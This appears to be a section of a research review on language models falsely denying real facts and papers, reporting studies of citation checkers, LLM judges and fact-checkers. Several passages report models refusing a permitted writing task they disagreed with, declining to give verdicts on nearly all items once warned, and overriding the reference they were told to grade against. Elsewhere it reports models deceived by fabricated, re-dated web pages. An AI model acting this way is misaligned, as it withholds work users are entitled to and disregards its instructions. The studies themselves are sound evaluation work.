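Finding a current source may not be enough, because old ones stay online. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 difficult questions whose answers change over days or weeks and tested 13 models on them. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it, the best result. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 34.0% to 64.6%.

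They traced each failure by checking whether the model had retrieved the necessary evidence, then asking it again with only that evidence. If it now succeeded, they added the other search results back. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most common cause of failure was that these other results misled the model, even though it could answer correctly without them.

In a controlled version, Hu and colleagues gave models fixed sets of documents. GPT-5.4-mini's results depended a lot on the kind of misleading document.

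| Documents supplied | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Correct sources only | 70.8% |
| Plus outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Plus outdated pages and pages on similar but different questions | 55.6% |
| Plus old news with new dates and fabricated claims, with web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same documents, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

Outdated pages alone did little harm, because the models could usually pick the newest document. Choosing the newest document fails if it answers a slightly different question, or if somebody has republished old news under a new date. The models also relied heavily on labels such as dates and web addresses. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of correct and outdated documents without changing the text, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of genuine and fabricated documents.

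Gemini 3's suspicion of Karpathy's articles was partly reasonable, because a model that accepts any recent-looking document is easy to deceive. Asking a model to judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% when web addresses were visible, but the same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy from 34.8% to 19.8%.

### Telling a model today's date

A model has no clock, so unless someone supplies the date, it has to infer one from its training text. Chat services can add the date to the system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, but developers building their own software may have to add it themselves. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends telling Gemini 3 Flash that the year is 2026 and that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. It also recommends turning on search for obscure or recent facts. Google doesn't report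 how much any of this helps.

Giving a model the correct date is sometimes not enough to stop it from denying recent events. The newsletter writer's system prompt included the correct date, but Gemini 3 treated it as part of the fiction. At least in their tests with the common search tool, Phukan and colleagues gave every model the date, a cutoff and an instruction to search for anything that might have changed since. The models still missed many changes. The researchers did not compare results with and without these instructions, so the instructions may have helped.

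A study of the reverse task offers a possible explanation. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as if from an earlier date, for example to describe Twitter as it was in 2009. The models revealed more information from after the date when told "Assume today is May 1, 2009" than when told to use only information from before that day. Both prompts set the same limit, but the first leaves the model to work out what the date implies. Models also followed the limit better when it came before the question rather than after.

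By analogy, telling a model "Today is 5 December 2026" may prevent fewer false denials than telling it explicitly that its information is nearly two years old and that it won't recognise many real things from the time since. Ding and colleagues did not test this. Such a warning could also make a model refuse too often, since dates alone seem to have triggered refusals in the small model that Kazei tested. A model that checks citations to last month's papers, or grades answers against a reference newer than its training text, would need the same warning and a way to look things up.

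## Citation checkers that flag real papers as invented

A citation checker has to decide whether each cited work exists. Flagging a real paper as invented is a false denial, and it also casts suspicion on whoever cited the paper. Researchers have measured this error better than any other kind of false denial, because they can use bibliographic databases to confirm that most real papers exist.

### Why conferences screen references

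Language models often invent references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for computer-science citations and found that between 14% and 95% were invalid, depending on the model. GPTZero, which sells detection software, ran its checker on 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and had people verify every flag. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues reported 100 invented citations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), these came from 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five reviewers.

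Other fields show a similar rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counted 20 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.

Some conferences now check references automatically. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, received 19,525 submissions for 2026. Its system extracted the references from each one and looked for them in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) reports a "significant false positive rate" but gives no figure. For example, the system would flag a real paper if the authors had translated its title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed every submission with flagged references. If they confirmed that a submission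 had invented references, ICLR rejected it without further review, but authors could appeal. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) collected 807 citations from 647 of the rejected submissions.

### How HALLMARK tests a checker

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test of 2,526 citations, of which 1,036 are genuine and 1,490 contain an error or are entirely made up. Nearly all the genuine citations are to papers from five machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023, taken from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography. Kim and colleagues kept a paper only if its title appeared in at least two databases and its authors and venue were consistent. If the paper had a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications), the DOI also had to lead to a record.

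These checks make the labels more reliable, but they exclude real papers that are missing from the databases, and those are probably the papers a checker is most likely to flag. The measured false-positive rates may therefore be too low for obscure papers.

The other citations contain 14 types of error. Some describe works that don't exist, while others alter a real one, for instance by replacing its authors or changing a famous title to "Attention Is All You Want". A flag on a genuine citation may therefore concern the venue rather than the paper's existence, so the false-positive rate is an upper limit on how often a model denies that a real paper exists.

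Kim and colleagues also corrected some of their own labels after an audit found that 27 citations labelled as hallucinated in the development set, the part used for the main results, were real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of these and Claude Opus 4.7 eight.

Twelve language models judged each citation as valid, hallucinated or uncertain, without any search tools. Kim and colleagues collected most of the answers in May 2026 and ran the two Claude models again in September. For comparison, they included a program that only checks whether a DOI leads to a record. The table shows seven of these 13 checkers on the 1,119 citations in the development set, leaving out "uncertain" answers. Its last column assumes that 2% of the citations in real use are invented.

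| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 25.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |

The false-positive rates range from 0.043 to 0.702. The DOI program has the lowest rate but misses nearly four-fifths of the errors. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest rate but misses more than half. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a high detection rate largely because it flags most citations, including seven in ten genuine ones.

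The exact rates are unstable. In a smaller test with four models, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Claude Opus 4.7's false-positive rate rose from 7.2% in May to 15.4% in September with the same prompt and model name, while its detection rate rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to changes in the online service that runs the model.

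### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a conference uses Claude Opus 4.7 to check 10,000 citations, of which 200 are invented. With a detection rate of 0.906, it flags about 181 of the invented ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.154, it also flags about 1,509 of the 9,800 genuine ones. Only 181 of the 1,690 flags are right, or about 11%. In general,

share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

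where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and p is the share of citations that are invented. This is the Bayesian rule for unfamiliar names in another form, with d/f as the multiplier. For Opus 4.7 the multiplier is about 5.9, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5.1 and 1.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The 2% figure is an estimate and may be too high. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked 9,012 references in 50 survey papers and found 13 fabrications, or 0.14%. The share at ICLR may have been similar. If its submissions averaged about 39 references each, as did the papers that Xu and colleagues examined, the 807 citations from rejected submissions would be about 0.1% of the total.

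If 0.14% of citations are invented, less than 1% of Opus 4.7's flags would be right. HALLMARK also counts some wrong details about real works as errors. Adding the wrong identifiers and altered details that İlter found raises the share of citations with errors to about 0.6%, and roughly 4% of the flags would then be right.

A checker with a very low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the citations it flags. Xu and colleagues ran their own checker, which searches databases and the web, on 2.2 million citations in published papers. It flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month checking them. Just over half (51.4%) were genuine academic works, 19.4% were websites and other non-academic sources, and 29.2% were invalid. The checker wrongly flagged only about 0.06% of the citations, but these mistakes outnumbered the correct flags because so few citations were invalid.

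In a paper with 39 genuine references, a checker with Opus 4.7's false-positive rate would flag about six as invented. *HalluCitation Matters* found that papers with several flagged references were more likely to contain an invented one, partly because errors in reading and matching references rarely occur several times in a row. This pattern may not hold for a language model that flags whatever it doesn't recognise, because a paper that covers an obscure subject or cites mostly new work could get many false flags at once.

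### Papers from after the models' training

Kim and colleagues tested newer papers with another 448 citations, 300 of them to genuine papers from 2024 and 2025. The table compares the May run's false-positive rates on these papers and the older ones.

| Model | 2021–2023 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
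| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |

GPT-5.1, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, flagged 56.2% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. It also flagged every altered or invented citation dated 2025, so its results for that year barely distinguished genuine citations from false ones.

GPT-5.4, whose cutoff is nearly a year later, did better but still flagged 28.0% of the 2024 papers, which its training data should cover, and 56.8% of the 2025 ones. A recent cutoff doesn't guarantee a low rate. Qwen3-235B, with a cutoff of June 2025, flagged 80.9% of the genuine papers from 2024 and 2025.

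The two Claude models have the latest cutoffs in the group, which Kim and colleagues estimate as August and October 2025 at the latest. Their false-positive rates may be low because they are well calibrated and don't treat an unfamiliar title as evidence of invention. They may also have seen the papers during training. All the genuine citations came from DBLP, whose records could be in their training data, and a model that has memorized a record will accept it even if it tends to flag unfamiliar papers as invented.

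To separate these explanations, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real recent papers and asked for each paper's authors and venue. They counted a paper as recalled if the model's list of authors overlapped with the actual list by at least half.

| Model | Papers recalled | Accepted as valid when recalled | Accepted as valid when not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 91% | 84% |
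| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 87% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | – | 8% |

Opus 4.7 accepted most of the papers whose authors it couldn't name, which supports the first explanation. But a model may recognise a title without being able to name the authors, just as the models that Calderon and colleagues tested could recall some facts only when given more context. Sonnet 4.6 accepted recalled papers much more readily, so memory probably explains part of its result. A decisive test would need real papers that the models could not have seen in training.

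### How database lookups can make the error worse

A checker can flag more real papers as invented when it has access to databases, even though lookups should reduce its mistakes about unfamiliar papers. Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per citation in sources such as the scholarly indexes Crossref and OpenAlex and the preprint site arXiv. Its detection rate rose from 83.7% to 96.7%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 41.1% to 47.8%.

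Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it had access to bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker that Kim and colleagues developed alongside the benchmark. On its own, bibtex-updater has a false-positive rate of 5.1%.

Kim and colleagues explain that the models tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup found no match. They applied the closed-world assumption to each database separately, although every database lacks many real papers. If three databases each lacked a different, random 35% of genuine papers, the chance that at least one lacked a given paper would be 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, while the chance that all three lacked it would be 0.35³, or about 4%.

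The measured results are close to this. Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for every citation in the development set, then applied three rules to the same search results.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any source lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half the sources have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

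The strictest rule cuts the false-positive rate to about a fifteenth of the loosest rule's, but it misses three-quarters of the errors. Many of the altered citations keep a real paper's title, so a title search finds that paper. If 2% of citations were invented, fewer than one in ten of the strict rule's flags would be right, slightly worse than Opus 4.7 without any lookups. Bibtex-updater recovers most of the lost detection by also checking for contradictions, such as authors who don't match the record.

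Lookups can also fail for technical reasons. Semantic Scholar, another index, rejected the researchers' access key during the tests. If a checker treats a failed request as "no record found", it can flag a real paper as invented. Indexes can take weeks or months to add new preprints, so lookups may be least reliable for the recent papers that models already tend to reject.

The first version of İlter's study, in January 2026, wrongly reported that 17% of the citations in the survey papers were "phantoms" that led to no real work. In November, İlter traced all 939 phantoms and found that none was a fabricated reference. The program had read the citations from PDF files and often joined a DOI to the text after it, which produced identifiers that didn't exist. Another 208 phantoms matched no reference at all and were probably fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

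The corrected study reads references from the authors' source files and separates "not found" from "not checked". Even so, most of the citations it couldn't confirm automatically were real. The 326 doubtful citations that İlter reviewed by hand included 189 real works that a further search located, 19 real works missing from the indexes, and 79 items such as blog posts and theses. Only 13 were fabricated. Most of these combined details of real works with invented authors or altered titles, and two had the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted.

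*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* describes another way to allow for gaps in databases. One large audit compared the share of unmatched references with the same share before language models were in use. Databases lacked many real works then too, so only the increase counts as possible fabrication. This method can estimate how many citations are invented, but it can't identify which ones.

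### Remedies and their costs

An "uncertain" verdict lets a checker pass doubtful cases to a person. When Kim and colleagues set aside the 10% of citations each model was least confident about, Opus 4.7's false-positive rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell only from 70.2% to 69.9%, because it was confident about most of its mistakes.

In the example with 10,000 citations, Opus 4.7 would wrongly flag roughly 650 fewer citations as invented but would leave 1,000 undecided. Checking all of those by hand would take more work in total than before.

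Kim and colleagues also tried warning the model in the prompt that its training data had a cutoff, without giving the date. They instructed it to answer "uncertain" if the citation might be from after the cutoff or if it couldn't confidently recall the paper. The false-positive rates below cover only the recent papers on which a model gave a definite verdict.

| Model | False-positive rate without warning | With warning | "Uncertain" on 2024–2025 citations | "Uncertain" on 2021–2023 citations |
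|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B stopped flagging genuine recent papers because they stopped giving verdicts on almost all of them. They also became uncertain about most older citations. Only Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about recent work while still judging most of the older work, and it left nearly half of the recent citations for someone else to check. A conference that used this warning would need to test it on each model.

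The best results came from a cascade, in which a lightweight checker decides the clear cases and a language model with search tools handles the rest. Bibtex-updater settled 882 of the 1,119 citations in the development set and passed the other 237 to Sonnet 4.6. Kim and colleagues then counted any citation that neither could settle as hallucinated. The cascade caught 99.0% of hallucinated citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones, which rose to 5.8% on a separate test set. If 2% of citations were invented, between a quarter and just over a third of the citations it flagged would be invented.

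Kim and colleagues describe this as an upper bound, because the program's checks partly mirror the benchmark's error types. The mix of citations may also make the cascade look better than it is. Sonnet 4.6 accepted only two of the 237 citations, and the cascade flagged the other 235. Since it flagged only 19 genuine citations in total, at least 216 of those flags were right. In a real set of references, most of the unsettled citations would probably be genuine, as most of the doubtful ones were in İlter's study. Flagging every unsettled citation would then be wrong far more often.

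The ranking also depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. If flagging a real paper cited with a wrong venue or similar error counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater alone does better than the cascade. *Source or It Didn't Happen* offers a benchmark that has three possible verdicts and records which field of a citation is wrong. That would make it easier to distinguish a paper that doesn't exist from one that appeared somewhere else.

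### Do other tests agree?

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared checkers on two sets of citations. The generated set has 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 that the researchers altered or invented. The real-world set has 2,889 genuine references and 467 with errors found in manuscripts. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| Checker | Detection rate, generated set | False-positive rate, generated set | Detection rate, real-world set | False-positive rate, real-world set |
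|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's own pipeline | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the two sets give consistent results, based on a statistical test showing that GPTZero caught the same share of false citations in both. But they did not include genuine citations in that test, and those results differ widely. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the genuine references in one set and nearly half in the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate went from 93.8% to 26.2%. A conference could not have predicted from the generated set how many genuine references either model would flag in real manuscripts. GPTZero flagged 47.0% of genuine references, which is why its staff needed to check the NeurIPS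 flags by hand.

CiteAudit's pipeline first compares a citation with those it has already verified. If none match, it searches the web, then scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and flags the citation only if neither search confirms it. The low false-positive rate fits HALLMARK's finding that a checker should not rely on a single failed lookup. However, the same team again built both the benchmark and the winning checker. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which might explain some of the erratic results.

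In a smaller test, Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid citations, with online search switched on. On average, the models accepted only 30% of the valid citations and rejected 46% of the invalid ones. If they rejected everything they didn't accept, they rejected valid citations more often (70%) than invalid ones. The small sample makes this result less reliable than those of the larger benchmarks, but it also shows models rejecting a large share of genuine papers.

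### Are little-cited papers flagged more often?

No study appears to report how the false-positive rate varies with a paper's citation count. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 flagged 28% of genuine papers from before its cutoff partly because it had trouble recognising long-tail papers. They also suggest paraphrased titles and differences between preprints and published versions as causes, but did not measure how much each contributed.

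The closest evidence is about models writing citations, not checking them. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that the accuracy of a model's references rose with the logarithm of the cited paper's citation count. Accuracy had a turning point at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. It learned titles and first authors earliest and hardly learned publication years. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar threshold of about 1,000 citations for GPT-4.1.

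If a checker relies on the same memory, it should flag little-cited papers more often. This could also explain some of the rise in false flags on recent papers, since a paper from 2025 has had little time to be cited. Kim and colleagues have published the models' verdicts on individual citations, so other researchers could add citation counts and compare papers from the same year. But apart from a few preprints, all the older genuine papers in the main test come from five major conferences, so the comparison would reveal little about how checkers treat theses, articles in local journals and other work that seldom appears in training data or databases.

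## Judges, fact-checkers and reward models that reject what they do not know

Developers also use language models as judges that grade other systems' answers, as fact-checkers for claims in the news, and as reward models that score text during training. The experiments suggest that judges reject answers mostly because the answers contradict something the judge has learned. Unfamiliarity matters less, though a judge might mark a right answer wrong because it has never come across it, much as a citation checker flags a real paper it does not know.

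### Grading against a reference answer

A judge often receives a question, a reference answer to treat as correct, and an answer to grade. It needs no knowledge of the subject, because it only has to decide whether the two answers agree. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges still grade by the reference when it contradicts what they know.

They took questions from four collections and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one of the same type. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. They also wrote two answers to each question, one matching the original reference and one matching the replacement. A judge that follows its instructions should accept the answer naming Joyce John II and reject the one naming Buffon. The table shows how often five of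 the 13 judges gave the right verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on PopQA.

| Judge | SciQ, original reference | SciQ, replaced reference | PopQA, original reference | PopQA, replaced reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 99.2% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 99.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 98.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.7% | 97.8% |
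| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, and these errors caused the largest losses. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so Llama, which scored 36.2%, must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference.

In Lee and colleagues' own tests, GPT-5 lost at most three percentage points on any of the four collections, which suggests that the problem is not a fundamental limitation of language models as judges, although they call it one. Larger models were not consistently better, but the thinking version of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary one.

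Lee and colleagues also took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the replacement reference. The gap in the judge's accuracy between the original and replacement references then nearly vanished. The researchers conclude that judges can follow the instructions and fail only when the reference conflicts with their knowledge.

That explanation is incomplete, because the original reference also contradicted the judge's answer to these questions. A judge that always favored its own answer should have done worse with the original reference, but the judges did not. Perhaps they had only weak beliefs about questions they got wrong, and so deferred to whatever reference they were given.

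Other results fit this reading. Judges made fewer errors when the replacement was an obscure person rather than a famous one, and when the question was about a quickly changing fact rather than a stable one. A judge with no information about the Ostrey Herring Fair would therefore probably accept "September" if the reference gave that month. It would be more likely to reject a correct answer about something that had stayed the same for decades but changed after the judge's knowledge cutoff.

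### Famous wrong answers and obscure right ones

Without a reference, a judge has to rely on its own knowledge. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), such judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit, which is the opposite of a false denial. Judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference leaves out.

A verifier may also have to pick the best of several candidate answers. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied whether famous names have an advantage. They tested 22 open models on PopMCQ, a set of multiple-choice questions they built from four existing collections. They had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each question and ranked these by Wikipedia page views, so that they could ask the same question with more or less famous wrong options. In one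 case, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, Marie de' Medici, whose page had fewer views.

In the version the researchers call the trap, all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. They report that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time here, and that correct answers and popular choices had a correlation of −0.89. Both figures are hard to interpret because, by design, every wrong answer in the trap is more popular than the right one. Accuracy is a fairer test, and the table shows it for the MuSiQue questions, including results for two commercial models that the researchers tested separately.

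| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Less popular wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The two commercial models were about nine percentage points less accurate with the famous options than with the obscure ones, but the three open models did no worse. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are so unrelated to the question that a model can easily rule them out. In another version, with one very popular wrong option and two moderately popular ones, the three open models' accuracy was three to six points lower than in the first column.

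Five open models also answered the MuSiQue questions without any options. When given the trap version of the questions they had answered correctly, they chose the right option only 52% of the time. So a model may know an answer and still fail to pick it from a list. It is unclear how much of this is due to the famous names, because the researchers do not give a comparable figure for the same questions with random options.

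One correction treats a model's probability for each option as the product of two parts, a preference for popular names and a belief based on the question. Suppose a verifier's knowledge favours an obscure right answer by 2 to 1, while familiarity favours a famous wrong one by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3 to 2 for the famous answer, so the verifier picks it. The correction estimates the preference for popular names and divides it out. This raised accuracy by up to 54 points under strong popularity pressure, but always choosing the least popular option would get every trap question right. The correction could do harm when the famous answer is correct.

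A verifier that picks one of several candidate answers can reject a true one simply by choosing another. If one system answers "the Ostrey Herring Fair" and another answers "the Port Ellery Herring Festival", the verifier may pick the better-known festival only because its name is more familiar. Checking each answer separately against a source would avoid this direct comparison, but PopMCQ does not test this.

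When the correct option was "None of the above", models chose it only 11% of the time on average and chose the most popular name listed 34% of the time. A list of names, like a question that presupposes that something exists, seems to make a denial less likely.

### Fact-checking from memory

Many fact-checkers have a third verdict for claims they can't settle. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 500 claims from memory and compared its verdicts with those of a system that used the same model but retrieved evidence first.

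| Verdict | From memory | With retrieved evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 99 | 142 |
| Refuted | 133 | 334 |
| Not enough evidence | 235 | 12 |
| Conflicting evidence | 33 | 12 |

From memory, the model withheld judgement on nearly half the claims and refuted far fewer than the system with evidence did. The published agreement rates allow a rough check on false denials. The system with evidence agreed with 108 of the model's 133 refutations, so the model refuted at most 25 (18%) of the 142 claims that the system supported. The model supported only about 38 of those 142, so for most of the rest it must have said that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting.

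This is good evidence against the idea that a verifier denies whatever it doesn't know. It also fits Song and colleagues' finding that many wrong "no" answers become "I don't know" when that option is available. However, the system with evidence also makes mistakes, so the 18% is a limit on disagreement with that system, not on error.

Bakke and Heggelund found a subtler bias in how the system searches. The system has the model write an imaginary fact-checking article about a claim, then looks for real text that resembles it. When asked to write one article supporting each claim and another refuting it, the model sometimes refused to support claims it believed to be false. Only 42% of the documents found using the two kinds of article appeared in both sets. The final verdicts changed little, but if the model's doubts shaped the search, the search could miss the only page that supports a true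 claim about something obscure.

A model can also withhold judgement by choosing the middle of a scale. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play various American adults and rate how believable claims were from 1 to 7. The claims concerned events after the model's October 2023 cutoff. GPT-4o wrote 240 false ones, and another 40 were true claims about the same events. Because a claim about a recent event may still concern a familiar subject, the researchers first asked the model what basis it had for judging each claim. Its answer was no reliable basis for 108 of the false claims and general knowledge of the topic for 122.

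The model gave true claims an average of 4.03 and the 108 false claims about 3.75, both close to the midpoint of 4. It could barely tell them apart, but it did not reject either kind outright. The comparison by basis of knowledge covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how the model rated true claims it knew nothing about.

Telling a model to look out for misinformation can make it doubt true claims too. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a description of common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its average rating of false ones did not fall. With an added reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false, the model separated true claims from false ones much better than it had without any instructions. Developers who tell a verifier to be suspicious should therefore also measure how the instruction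 affects its ratings of true claims.

People on social media often ask for fact-checks of claims that turn out to be true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests to Grok, the AI system on the social network X, to check whether posts were true. Grok gave clear verdicts on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them true. These are Grok's own verdicts, but another AI system with web search agreed with more than four-fifths of a sample of them. If about half of doubted posts are true, wrongly rejecting a tenth of the true claims causes about as many mistakes as wrongly accepting a tenth of the false ones.

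A checker that called every claim false would look accurate on collections of professional fact-checks, because journalists mostly write about falsehoods. Only 4.3% of the 214,646 fact-checked claims that Guo and colleagues analysed were rated true.

### When supplied evidence changes the verdict

With retrieved evidence, Llama 3.1 could judge nearly all the claims it had been unable to judge from memory, which fits Du and colleagues' results on susceptibility. Evidence is less likely to change a model's answer when the model already holds a strong belief, as the replaced references show.

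With its usual prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 48.7 percentage points lower with replaced references than with the originals. A stronger instruction to follow the reference only reduced the gap to 34.1 points, and asking the model to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. Reasoning helped when the replacement was wrong but plausible. Lee and colleagues think that when a reference looks absurd, reasoning leads the model to rely more on what it learned in training.

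Evidence can also mislead when it is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that a document is out of date. It used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet, because their publisher lists which ones have replaced others. Each answer shown to a judge cited one RFC as current on a certain date. The judge saw the title, date and abstract of both that RFC and a newer one, but no explicit statement that one replaced the other.

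In most versions of the test, the judge also saw a line from a record of replacements. When the record was complete, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half the entries. The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record says "in force", with a warning that it is incomplete |
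|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judges did much worse with an incomplete record than with none, even though they had both documents in front of them. "No replacement recorded" was true, but they mostly treated it as if no replacement existed. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to a record that the judges could read. In effect, they denied a real replacement, though they seldom said so and usually passed the answer without comment.

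The judges left some disagreements between the record and the documents unreported because their reply format had no option for them. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, while the other three judges rarely or never did.

Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored nearly all the lost catches for the three commercial models. But it also brought back false alarms about RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of 48 such documents outdated, up from none without the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the whole record, even the parts that were right.

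A developer who gives a judge a record should therefore say which parts of it are complete, as completeness assertions do for knowledge bases. The judge might then count a claim's absence from the record as evidence against the claim only where the record is complete, though Shah and colleagues tested only a general warning.

### Why a second judge adds little

If one verifier rejects a claim, an obvious response is to ask another. How much the second opinion is worth depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this as

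P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. They use it for false claims that both models accept, but the arithmetic is the same for true claims that both reject.

Suppose two citation checkers each catch 90% of invented papers and wrongly flag 15% of real ones, and 2% of citations are invented. A flag from one checker is right about 11% of the time. If the checkers' errors are independent, both flag 2.25% of real papers, and a citation flagged by both has a 42% chance of being invented. If their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.56, both flag 9.4% of real papers, and the chance that a citation flagged by both is invented falls to about 16%.

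That value of ρ comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, who asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

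which gives about 1.4 for these three. Ten judgements from five smaller open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

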